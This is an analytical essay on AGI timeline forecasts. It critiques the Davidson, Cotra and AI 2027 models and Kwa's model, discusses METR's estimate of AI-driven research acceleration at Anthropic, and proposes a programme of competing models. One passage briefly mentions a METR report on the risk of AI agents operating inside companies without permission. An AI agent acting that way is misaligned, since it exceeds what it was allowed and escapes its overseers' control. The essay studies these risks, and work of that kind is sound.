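The first was the growth rate of effective compute. Epoch AI had found that each year the physical computation used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold and algorithms became three times as efficient. Effective compute was therefore growing about 12-fold a year, while Davidson's original settings implied about 2.5-fold.

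The second was the training requirement, which Davidson had put at 10³⁶ FLOP. Crox guessed that the best AI of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and he kept Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to full automation takes about six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Together, these lowered the requirement to about 2 × 10³² FLOP.

| Version of the model | Full automation of the economy |
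|---|---|
| Davidson's original settings | About 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

Crox then worked through three scenarios, which gave 2026, 2027–28 and 2035, and settled on a mean of 2030. His first change is more convincing than his second because it replaces old growth rates with measured ones. The second replaces one guess with another, and Crox acknowledged that the 2.5% was hard to support with evidence. He also calculated the scenarios in a spreadsheet that left out most of Davidson's feedback loops, so they changed the model as well as its inputs.

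Crox also examined the interactive version of the model. As far as he could tell, it recalculated the largest training run continuously, as if a company could train a new AI instantly. It also had no delay between developing an AI and using it. Real companies need months for both, so the model probably makes takeoff too fast. Davidson discussed the update with Crox and suggested improvements, so the check was well informed but not fully independent.

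### The error in Biological Anchors

Crox's growth rate of 12-fold a year also moves Ajeya Cotra's forecast from 2050 to 2031, without changing her estimate of what transformative AI requires. At that rate, closing her gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes 12 / log₁₀(12), or about 11 years, instead of 30.

Scott Alexander, who also helped write the *AI 2027* scenario, used Crox's work in his Astral Codex Ten post on what had gone wrong with Cotra's forecast. He concluded that Cotra's main error was estimating algorithmic progress at about 30% a year when the true figure was about 200%.

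Cotra had relied mostly on one paper, which measured how much computation was needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the best method needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test like image classification. But later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task, and researchers had already found most of the possible improvements. Progress at the frontier was much faster. Even without Cotra's adjustment, her source implied efficiency gains of only 68% a year.

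Crox estimates that actual growth was 12-fold a year and Alexander 10.7-fold, because they used slightly different estimates of growth in physical computation (about 4-fold and 3.6-fold). Their figures for the growth that forecasters had expected are harder to reconcile. Crox gives 2.5-fold for Davidson's model, while Alexander gives 3.6-fold for both Cotra's and Davidson's. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 together imply growth of 2.4-fold to 2.6-fold a year. If she had expected 3.6-fold growth throughout, her date would have been about 2042. Alexander may have used the wrong number, since 3.6 is also his figure for actual growth in physical computation, or he may have meant a shorter period.

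This matters for how much of the error to blame on algorithms. Alexander wrote that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close. The crossing-time formula, with her post-2025 assumptions as the starting point, supports him only in part:

| What is corrected | Growth in physical computation | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
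| Nothing | 1.87× | 1.3× | 31 | 2051 |
| Algorithms only | 1.87× | 3.0× | 16 | 2036 |
| Physical computation only | 3.6× | 1.3× | 18 | 2038 |
| Both | 3.6× | 3.0× | 12 | 2032 |

Algorithmic progress was the larger error, but not by much.

Critics had noticed the weak input years earlier. The blogger Nostalgebraist mentioned, almost in passing, that the forecast of algorithmic progress was based on a single paper about image classifiers. Cotra herself had said that she spent less time on this forecast than on any other main part of the model. Two years after her report, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for such inputs instead of distributions.

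Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method because he did not trust the comparisons with brains and expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks that no such shift has happened and that effective compute has remained a good measure of progress. Reasoning models, which use much more computation on each answer, are the best candidate for such a shift, but Alexander considers their effect too small to explain an error of about 20 years. Yudkowsky was still right that AGI would probably come sooner than Cotra's model suggested.

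### A curve that reaches infinity

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, examined the 300 or so lines of code behind the *AI 2027* timelines forecast. titotal is the pseudonym of a computational physicist, who asked Eli Lifland, one of the forecast's two main authors, to check the critique for factual errors before publishing it.

The main target was the "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then n doublings take

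time = T × [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ] / α

As n increases, (1 − α)ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches T / α. Here that is 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months:

| Number of doublings | Months from the start | Time horizon, starting from 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.3 | 256 working hours |
| 20 | 39.5 | About 130 working years |
| 30 | 43.1 | About 130,000 working years |
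| Infinitely many | 45 | Infinite |

The curve therefore reaches infinity around the end of 2028. Past that point, the formula gives meaningless answers. (Ten doublings at a steady 4.5 months also take 45 months, but that is a coincidence.)

The starting time horizon does not appear in T / α, so it has no effect on when the curve reaches infinity. If AI in March 2025 had managed only tasks of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, a horizon 60 billion times shorter, this curve would reach Nikola Jurkovic's threshold of 250 working hours only about 15 months later than it does from 15 minutes. When a Reddit user tried this in the full simulation, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035, presumably because many runs used other curves.

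titotal acknowledged that a curve that eventually breaks down can still be a fair approximation over a short range. The *AI 2027* model also stops using the curve once AI reaches the required time horizon. But a modeller needs a reason to choose this curve over others that rise faster than an exponential, and titotal found the reasons weak. The forecasters had not explained why they chose 10% and used the same value in every run. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points and could hardly tell the fits apart. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite time horizon and the other a time horizon of a few months.

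The model's assumption about how much AI speeds up research also conflicted with an estimate by Jurkovic, one of its authors. When titotal ran this part of the model backwards, it implied that AI progress was about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools were making algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster.

Some of the problems were in the description of the model. The forecasters' preferred method was supposed to start by extrapolating scores on RE-Bench, the set of AI research engineering tasks, but the code never used the curve they had fitted to those scores. Instead, each forecaster estimated the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench. Lifland said the curve had informed these estimates, but they differed a good deal from it. titotal at first called the write-up false on this point, then apologised after finding the estimates in one of its tables. A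 widely shared graph of the forecast had not come from the model either.

By titotal's account, Lifland disagreed about method but accepted several specific criticisms. He dropped one argument for the superexponential curve that if anything counted against it, and agreed to explain the RE-Bench step better. He also compared the widely shared graph with real runs of the model and agreed that the graph was not representative. A version released in June 2025 let the 10% vary between runs. More broadly, the forecasters argued that the time-horizon curve mattered less because they preferred the RE-Bench method. This is only partly convincing, because the RE-Bench method uses the same kind of curve for part of its forecast.

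### One parameter and 21 years

The AI Futures Project replaced that forecast in December 2025, but the new model still depended heavily on whether each doubling takes less time than the last. Thomas Kwa of METR found that changing only the parameter for this could move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

Kwa doubted that anyone could estimate the parameter well, because time horizon is too poorly defined. His own model leaves time horizon out, and its dates vary much less. The inputs that matter most are how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how much additional effective compute is needed to automate further tasks. Kwa found that 99% automation would come after 2036 only if both values were high.

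A narrower range does not make the model more accurate, however. Kwa wanted to test the model on data from before 2026 but thought this was probably not feasible. The model mainly describes AI automating AI research, and there was very little of that before 2025.

The AI Futures Project moved in the same direction as Kwa when it switched to coding uplift in August 2026, and reported that its dates had become only slightly earlier.

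### Grading AI 2027

The *AI 2027* scenario made checkable predictions about 2025 and 2026. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outsider's assessment from 2025, found that everything the scenario had predicted for August had essentially happened by the end of September. The scenario had appeared in April, and five months of predicted progress had taken six, so progress ran at 83% of the predicted pace.

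Lifland and Kokotajlo based their own grade of about 65% on the pace they calculated for each numerical prediction. The result for 2025 ranged from 58% to 66%, depending on how they combined the categories. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave 75%, but they thought this measure was worse. Their later grade, also about 75%, came from new data in July 2026.

In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, that transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo did not adopt the 65% dates as a forecast, partly because they expected growth in computation and research staff to slow.

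The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came largely from benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are weak evidence of what AI can do in real work. The authors estimated that AI was providing only 17% of the uplift they had predicted by then. AI companies' revenue was at 80% of the prediction. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the forecast. That answers part of the objection, but the scenario is about AI speeding up AI research, and revenue is a poor substitute for measuring that uplift.

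In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the scenario with data from OpenAI and Google on their internal research work. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's time horizon was 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times as long as Google's. If time horizons double every four months, a 111-fold gap is about 27 months of progress.

This is good evidence that a time horizon doesn't measure the length of real job that AI can do. It is weaker evidence against the forecast, because the forecast extrapolated METR's benchmark. Lifland had required a time horizon of ten years for a superhuman coder, partly because METR's tasks are easier than real work. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew more slowly from June to October 2026 than the scenario implied, which is harder to explain by the difference between METR's tasks and real work.

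### METR's look inside Anthropic

In November 2026, evidence suggested that the modellers' latest forecasts were too slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks. These staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its AI for free for the work.

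The main measurement was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, possibly because the index had scored Anthropic's earlier models too low. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3.

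METR then estimated how much of this acceleration was due to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain it. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Readers cannot check much of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

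Lifland and colleagues used these figures to estimate a 1.7-fold speed-up. (If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, the speed-up is 2^0.8, or 1.74.) By this measure, AI was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although its authors had recently graded progress at 75% of the predicted pace.

The group's most aggressive model-based forecast had given this less than a 4% chance, which is strong evidence against the model if METR's estimate is right. If the total acceleration was only 1.3-fold, the same calculation puts AI's contribution at about 1.2-fold, which would have been much less surprising. Other informed people had also expected less. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz was not surprised, because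 Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5-fold six weeks earlier.

### The revised forecasts

Within days of METR's report, Lifland and his co-authors moved their forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. They mean AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually every task before 2028, again assuming no large deliberate slowdown.

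| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra uplift from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson | During 2027 |
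| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date and deserves the least trust. The forecasters kept only runs of the model that had reached the observed pace by November, which fewer than 4% did even with the most aggressive inputs. If METR's estimate was surprising because an input was wrong, this filtering is a sensible correction. But if the model's structure was wrong, the remaining runs match the data for the wrong reasons and may not predict what comes next any better. The dates became later when the forecasters also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026.

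In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that people, including himself in an earlier post, had reacted too strongly. METR had ruled out training computation as the main cause of the faster progress, but not the computation that researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive will want to give them more computation for experiments. Tadepalli calculated that if this computation had grown at twice its usual rate, that alone would have sped up progress by a factor of 1.24.

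That would explain about 31% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, so AI or something else would have to explain most of it. But if the true acceleration was 1.4-fold, it would explain 64%. Tadepalli's objection therefore depends a good deal on which of METR's estimates is right.

Tadepalli also doubted the staff reports. In informal polls at Anthropic, reported uplift had reached 12-fold by October 2026. He calculated that if uplift were even sevenfold, Anthropic should be more willing to fire 98% of its researchers than to give up the latest AI. OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues, which he calculated implies an uplift of about 1.3-fold. This seems a serious problem for the method that extends staff reports, and Lifland and colleagues had warned that those reports might be too optimistic.

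Tadepalli's other main point is that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, so its report gives no evidence about the last step of the forecast, where AI might still struggle to collect data in other fields. The 35–65% forecast depends on this step, but the forecast for a superhuman AI researcher does not. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that dates should move earlier but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

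### What outsiders could catch

Outsiders were good at finding errors in published models, and they could do so without waiting for AI to improve. titotal needed only the code and some algebra to show that the starting time horizon hardly mattered, and Kwa found the most sensitive parameter by varying it. But neither check could establish the right date. titotal's critique gave people reason to doubt a forecast of 2027, and the replacement model gave later dates. METR's estimate then suggested that those dates were too late.

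Critics could tell that Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress was poorly supported, and Hobbhahn guessed which way it was wrong, but they could not tell by how much until Epoch AI had several more years of data. A second modelling team in 2020 might have chosen a different source and produced an earlier date, which would at least have shown how much the forecast depended on this one input.

The sustained acceleration at Anthropic showed up once METR included models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz notes that anyone looking only at released models could reasonably have seen a single jump, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate. Reading the code would not have revealed the acceleration, and public data would not have settled the question. Other modellers can use METR's estimate in their own timeline models, but they cannot repeat the measurement without access to the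 unreleased models.

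## Why have so few groups built rival models?

Outside modellers cannot repeat METR's measurements at Anthropic, but secrecy explains only part of the shortage. In 2021, when models used public figures on chips, algorithms and brains, Karnofsky was already complaining that there was no field of AGI forecasting. Other possible reasons are that no profession rewards the work, few donors fund it, people get little credit for checking models, and many doubt that a more accurate date for AGI would be useful.

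### No discipline of its own

No single discipline covers all the knowledge behind the forecasts that Karnofsky relied on. An economist who spends two years learning about neural networks to estimate when AGI will arrive may write a paper that neither economists nor computer scientists want to publish.

Epoch AI had a related difficulty with *GATE*, its model of investment and automation. Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan* is a review by someone who knew AI forecasting but had little background in the relevant economics. The reviewer suspected that the paper was mainly for academic economists, and would have structured it quite differently for forecasters, opening with some example predictions. The review describes these forecasters as people like the reviewer, "Tom, Daniel K., Eli" and others who know the details, which suggests that this audience is small.

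The people who built the main models mostly worked for grant-makers and small non-profits. The AI Futures Project lists seven staff and names two of them as lead authors of its model. One of the two, Brendan Halstead, is still finishing a mathematics degree. Economists began to contribute in 2026, but they relied partly on METR's money and staff, so they are not yet a separate community.

Examples from other fields suggest that modellers don't need an established discipline. Charney's panel relied mostly on unpublished climate simulations, and three outsiders forecast COVID-19 deaths better than most of the experienced flu groups. But the climate modellers had jobs at government laboratories, and the COVID-19 outsiders could submit their forecasts to a hub that was open to anyone and scored the entries. AGI modellers have had only a few interested employers and no comparable hub.

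### Who pays for the models

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, employed Cotra and Davidson when they built their models. Karnofsky explained that the organisation wanted the forecasts to guide its grants. It has also paid for most of Epoch AI's work. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of at least $70,000. Coefficient Giving has donated $47.8 million since June 2022, about 96% of the total across donations with stated amounts. More than half of the $47.8 million came in 2026, including a $22.7 million grant in October.

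The AI Futures Project gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grant-maker, and one individual donor. In an appeal on the fundraising site Manifund, it reported $1.44 million from the fund and $3.05 million from private donors (AI Futures Project, 2025).

A modelling team would cost little compared with these grants. Epoch AI (2026) reported spending $5 million in 2025, when it had 21 full-time staff, or about $240,000 each. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, budgeted $4.1 million for about 13 people in 2026, or roughly $320,000 each (*2025 Fundraiser*, 2025). At those rates, three modellers would cost $0.7–1 million a year, and October's grant to Epoch AI would fund them for more than 20 years.

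A general lack of money is therefore a poor explanation for the shortage of rival models, at least by 2026. Donors who care about AGI have paid for data, benchmarks and public communication, but much less for rival models. It is unclear whether they turned modellers away or few asked for funding.

Some useful research did lack a funder. In January 2026 Epoch AI was seeking money for a study of whether a shortage of training data would slow AI progress. It expected the work to take about three months. Four of the timeline models leave this factor out, so the study could have exposed an error they share.

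It is harder to say how the concentration of funding affects the models' independence, but the people involved have close links. At the start of 2026, Davidson and Cotra held two of the four seats on Epoch AI's board. Luke Muehlhauser, who manages Coefficient Giving's grants for AI governance, told Epoch AI that the funder had often taken parameter values from Epoch's reports for its own new analysis of timelines. The funder was therefore basing its forecast partly on data it had paid for, from an organisation whose board included two people who had written its earlier forecasts.

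None of this shows that a funder influenced a result, and Open Philanthropy's record is some evidence against it. According to Karnofsky, Cotra's framework gave transformative AI about an 80% chance by 2100, while Davidson's calculation, based on how many years researchers had already tried and failed, gave about 20%. A funder that wanted a particular answer would be unlikely to publish both. A dominant funder can still limit the range of models if it mainly hears from people who share its view of what is worth modelling.

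AI companies also pay Epoch AI for some of its work. Google DeepMind commissioned a report on whether AI could keep scaling until 2030. The report concluded that each potential bottleneck could probably be overcome. Epoch AI publishes a list of its larger clients, and considers whether it will have full editorial independence before it takes on a project. These precautions are sensible, but a similar finding from a team with different clients would be more reassuring.

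### Checking in spare time

titotal wrote the critique of the *AI 2027* timelines forecast in spare time, and it grew almost as long as the document it criticised. The forecasters paid titotal $500 in appreciation. A quicker look had missed most of the problems. In *The practical value of flawed models*, another reader recalled trying out the code and setting the chance of superexponential growth to about zero because the curve looked suspicious. This reader had not noticed how strangely it behaved, or several other flaws that titotal found.

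The reviewer of *GATE* spent around three hours on it and skipped or skimmed some sections. As far as they could tell, the model's assumptions amounted to ignoring what AI might do once it was faster or more capable than people, which they considered a fatal flaw. But they were not sure whether different settings would solve the problem, and one simulation on the model's website never finished. Finding out whether the objection was right would have taken much longer.

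Modellers often work fast too. Kwa built his eight-parameter model in about 15 hours, and he noted in the write-up METR published that none of its components were new. In a later post about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers, he disclosed that Claude had checked the maths but no other person had. Lifland and colleagues published their November forecast five days after METR's assessment and warned that the modelling might contain some errors. Working quickly makes sense if AGI could be a year or two away, but it leaves volunteer critics little time to examine one forecast before the next appears.

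Reviewers spend longer when an organisation makes review their job, as Bernanke's team did at the Bank of England. METR's work measuring Anthropic's progress took roughly 1,100 hours, but no timeline model seems to have had an outside audit on that scale.

Careful modelling does not attract much attention either. One reader of John Crox's update to Davidson's model was puzzled that it had about a tenth as many upvotes as a recent piece of fiction about an AI takeover. Another did not know why they had never seen it. Someone suggested in a separate comment that the website tends not to show people new posts with few upvotes.

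Organisations also have reasons to favour work that reaches more people. In 2025 Epoch AI published 40 issues of its newsletter, ten times as many as in 2024, but 30% fewer reports and papers. It said this was because its audience was busy and the industry moved fast. After the success of the *AI 2027* scenario, the AI Futures Project gave itself a 50–75% chance of prioritising role-playing exercises for officials and companies, and a 25–50% chance of prioritising improvements to its forecasts. Austin Chen, who approved the project's appeal on Manifund, doubted that it needed more researchers and suggested hiring people who could reach a wide audience. The group still published a new timeline model in December 2025.

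Publicity can also attract critics. titotal had been content to ignore the *AI 2027* forecast and wait for it to fail, but decided to examine the code because the scenario kept spreading. This supports Karnofsky's expectation that better critics would appear once the subject was better known.

The lack of reward better explains why there are so few audits than why there are so few models. Climate modellers also get little credit for running the simulations that other scientists analyse, yet their field grew.

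### The best data are inside the companies

METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, says Anthropic let it see material including measurements from the main stages of training, the computation used in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts of how a future model would perform. A modeller outside the company has to estimate most of these.

In return, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. According to METR, Anthropic said it had removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

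Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Rival modellers would probably want this analysis most, because their dates depend on whether a lack of computation, data or good ideas will slow AI research. Tadepalli's objection to the 2027 forecasts, for example, was partly about how much computation researchers had for experiments.

METR also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Independent teams are especially useful in such cases because they might interpret the evidence differently, but they can't do so without access to it.

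A British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December, citing commercial sensitivity, in a letter titled *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. The committee's chair replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026). Byrne argued that a good reason not to publish the material was no reason to withhold it from a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Even if the committee gets one, modellers will have no new numbers to use.

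Anthropic and its competitors have sometimes had less reason for secrecy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. It examined the risk that AI agents would operate inside the companies without permission. Evidence about that risk is probably less useful to competitors than evidence about what makes AI research faster. Forecasters want evidence about research speed for much the same reason competitors do, so some secrecy is hard to avoid in AGI forecasting.

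### Would a better date change anything?

Some people think forecasters already spend too much effort on dates. A campaigner for a pause in AI development has argued that plans are too fragile if every new forecast changes them. The campaigner had seen people abandon projects that would do the most good around 2029 in favour of quicker but worse ones.

A made-up example shows when this argument works. Suppose a quick project does 3 units of good a year from the start of 2027, and a slow one does 10 units a year from the start of 2029. Both stop being useful when AGI arrives, at the start of either 2029 or 2032.

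| AGI arrives at the start of | Good done by the quick project | Good done by the slow project |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 6 | 0 |
| 2032 | 15 | 30 |

If *p* is the chance of the earlier date, the slow project is better when

30(1 − p) > 6p + 15(1 − p)

which means when *p* is below 15/21, or about 71%. A new forecast that raises *p* from 30% to 60% should change nothing, although the median date moves by three years. One that raises it from 60% to 80% should change the plan. The campaigner is therefore right that people can ignore many updates, but they need a reasonable estimate of *p* to know which ones.

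Someone who disagreed with the campaigner agreed that people rely too much on a single median year, but argued that evidence-based forecasts had already persuaded people in government to take advanced AI seriously. The campaigner replied that dates create panic and encourage people to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the risk. That may be true for campaigning, but funders do seem to use the dates. Muehlhauser called AI timelines "a key crux" for Coefficient Giving's strategy on AI grants.

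A separate objection is that companies, governments and workers adapt slowly, so the date when AI becomes capable of most work is a poor guide to when life will change. Respondents to the 2023 survey of AI researchers expected the full automation of labour decades after machines could outperform people at every task, which fits this view. But modellers can include slow adoption. A model in which the pace of change depends on organisations would probably share fewer errors with the existing models than another model based on METR's time horizons. The objection is also weaker for the automation of AI research, because an AI company can use its own systems without waiting for the rest of the economy.

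Doubts like these probably affect who builds the models. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away, or that the question makes no sense, has little reason to spend a year estimating its date. Karnofsky considered the possibility that the experts with the best counterarguments found the idea too silly to discuss. If so, the modellers will mostly be people who already expect AGI fairly soon, and funding more of them would not make their errors much less correlated.

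### Which of these causes can change?

Climate and pandemic modellers also had few outcomes to learn from, yet both fields gained dozens of groups. Public bodies such as the US Department of Energy and the CDC wanted the results and paid for comparing them. AGI forecasting has had no such public sponsor. Its main private funder wanted forecasts to guide its own grants and may have been satisfied with one or two good models.

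Both fields also had more to build on. Climate modellers could borrow from weather forecasting, and epidemiologists had established methods and years of flu data. Growth economics is the closest equivalent for AGI modellers, but its researchers have only recently started to work on the problem.

Funders could pay for rival models and proper audits without waiting for a scientific advance. They could also look for modellers who doubt that AGI is near. Access to company data would be harder to arrange. A company can admit a second team of assessors, but it will resist publishing anything that helps its competitors. Because AGI will arrive at most once, it will always be very hard to tell which of several models is best, but groups can still build them.

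## What would a competing research programme require?

A programme of competing AGI models would need shared data, standard experiments, common outputs, people who rebuild each other's models, scored predictions, and teams that start from different premises. Nobody seems to have published a complete design. Some parts exist, and Sarma and colleagues recommended others in their RAND report. The rest is inference from how climate, weather and epidemic modellers organise their work.

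| Part | What exists | What Sarma and colleagues recommend | Further step inferred from other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared inputs | Epoch AI's databases, METR's time horizons | One table of every model's assumptions | Numbered releases with fixed values |
| Standard experiments | Single runs by single authors | Sensitivity tests on the main inputs | Every team runs the same four |
| Common outputs | Percentiles for the AI Futures Project's milestones | Standard question formats | Intermediate quantities, dated every six months |
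| Rebuilding | Public code for several models | Independent replication | A rebuild from the written description alone |
| Scored predictions | Tournaments and panels for people | Tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away | Models enter as well as people |
| Different premises | A few growth economists | Researchers from other disciplines | A reserved share of the funding |

### What RAND recommended

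Sarma and colleagues wrote their recommendations as a request for proposals. Besides replication and competing models, they want "red teams", groups that construct scenarios in which a leading forecast fails. They suggest the US National Science Foundation and two government research agencies, DARPA and IARPA, as funders, alongside private philanthropy. IARPA sponsored a similar effort from 2011 to 2015, a forecasting tournament that identified people and methods much more accurate than simple baselines.

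They also argue that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, with the work spread across universities, civil society, governments and international partners. One of their examples is Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, which OpenAI paid for and whose problems and solutions it could mostly access. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Any programme would probably rely on Epoch AI's data, so it would need strict rules for disclosing such arrangements.

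Forecasters can be independent of AI companies and still share each other's views. Sarma and colleagues thanked Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo for feedback, but also Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to spread through the economy slowly. Their recommendations would bring in more outsiders, but don't specify which experiments the competing models should run or what the work would cost.

### Shared inputs

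Modellers can download Epoch AI's data on AI models, chips, chip sales and data centres, but they choose different values for what sounds like the same quantity. John Crox assumed that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and Thomas Kwa assumed five times. Tadepalli's central estimate is equivalent to 2.5 times, within a range of 1.5 to 7.5, although he was mainly interested in how fast the cost of running AI falls, rather than the cost of training it. Estimates also depend on the period chosen. In METR's data, the time horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025, but every 131 days if the calculation starts in 2023.

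A programme could publish a numbered release of inputs twice a year, giving each quantity a definition, a period, and low, central and high values. Numbering the releases matters because researchers revise old data, as they did when they roughly doubled their estimate of AI use at work in November 2024. With a fixed release, readers could tell whether a forecast had changed because of new data or a change to the model. Newcomers would also get the same starting point as established teams, as they do in weather forecasting.

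The rate of efficiency progress probably deserves the most work. Tadepalli calculated that knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration, while knowing all his other inputs would remove 24%. Acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of his simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

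### A standard experiment, worked by hand

Suppose AI has six orders of magnitude of effective compute left to cross, which was Tom Davidson's estimate for going from 1% to full automation. At the recent growth rate of about 12-fold a year, and at fourfold, which is roughly what remains if algorithms stop improving, the waits are

6 / log₁₀(12) = 5.6 years

6 / log₁₀(4) = 10.0 years

Now imagine two teams. Team A assumes steady growth of 12-fold a year and publishes a wait of 5.6 years. Team B assumes that growth starts at fourfold, but that AI increasingly helps with research. In its model, the number of orders of magnitude gained per year rises in proportion to the distance covered, and has doubled by the end. The wait is then

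(6 / log₁₀(4)) × ln 2 = 6.9 years

The two published answers are only 1.3 years apart, so the teams seem to agree. In the standard experiment, both teams run their models at both growth rates:

| Model | Starting growth of 12-fold a year | Starting growth of fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Team A (steady growth) | 5.6 years | 10.0 years |
| Team B (growth speeds up) | 3.9 years | 6.9 years |

The inputs are the same within each column, so the difference must come from the structure of the models, where Team B's feedback shortens the wait by 31%. The structure is the same within each row, and the lower growth rate makes the wait 79% longer. The teams disagree a great deal about both structure and growth rate, but the effects nearly cancel out. Someone who saw only the published answers might take them as independent confirmation of each other.

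Real models are harder to compare, because some do not use effective compute. The organisers would do better to fix quantities that most models can accept, such as physical computation, spending and the number of researchers, and let each team convert them into the inputs its model uses. A team whose model cannot use one of these quantities should report that, since it is also a structural difference.

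### Three more experiments

In one test, each team would hold AI's contribution to research at its present level and see how much later its forecast date for AGI becomes. Kwa's model would show fairly weak feedback. At the midpoints of his ranges, the exponent on labour is about 0.21. At 90% automation, software therefore improves (0.625 / 0.1)^0.21, or about 1.5, times as fast as it would if automation had stayed at 37.5%, with everything else equal. At 99% automation, the factor is about 2.4. A model in which AI quickly replaces whole research teams would show a much larger difference.

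One experiment would model a halt to growth in computation. Tadepalli has already run a stricter version, in which the number of researchers doesn't grow either. If software alone improved fivefold a year, crossing six orders of magnitude would take 8.6 years. But in Kwa's model computation also speeds up software research, and at the midpoints of his ranges a year's growth in computation makes software progress about 1.9 times as fast. Halting that growth would therefore slow software progress, and the wait would exceed 8.6 years unless AI's help made up the loss. Governments could use this experiment to estimate how long a limit on computing power would delay AI.

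*Lower returns to research.* Each team would assume that extra research effort produces half as much improvement as in its usual run. Halving Tadepalli's central return for efficiency lowers it from 1.07 to about 0.53, well below the value of 1 needed for self-sustaining acceleration. Kwa's dates seem less sensitive. One of his parameters sets how quickly improvements become harder to find, and when he moved it close to the top of its range, full automation (99%) came in 2034 instead of 2032. This is probably because computation keeps growing in Kwa's model but not in Tadepalli's. Running both models with and without that growth would show whether it explains the difference.

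### Outputs that someone can score

Comparing models requires more than a median date from each. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published forecasts for an automated coder in which Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's medians were just over two years apart. But Kokotajlo was 90% confident that it would arrive by April 2030, and Lifland by October 2070. Each team should report at least the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for the same few milestones. It should also predict, at six-month intervals, earlier indicators such as training computation, time horizon, coding uplift and the share of research that AI has automated.

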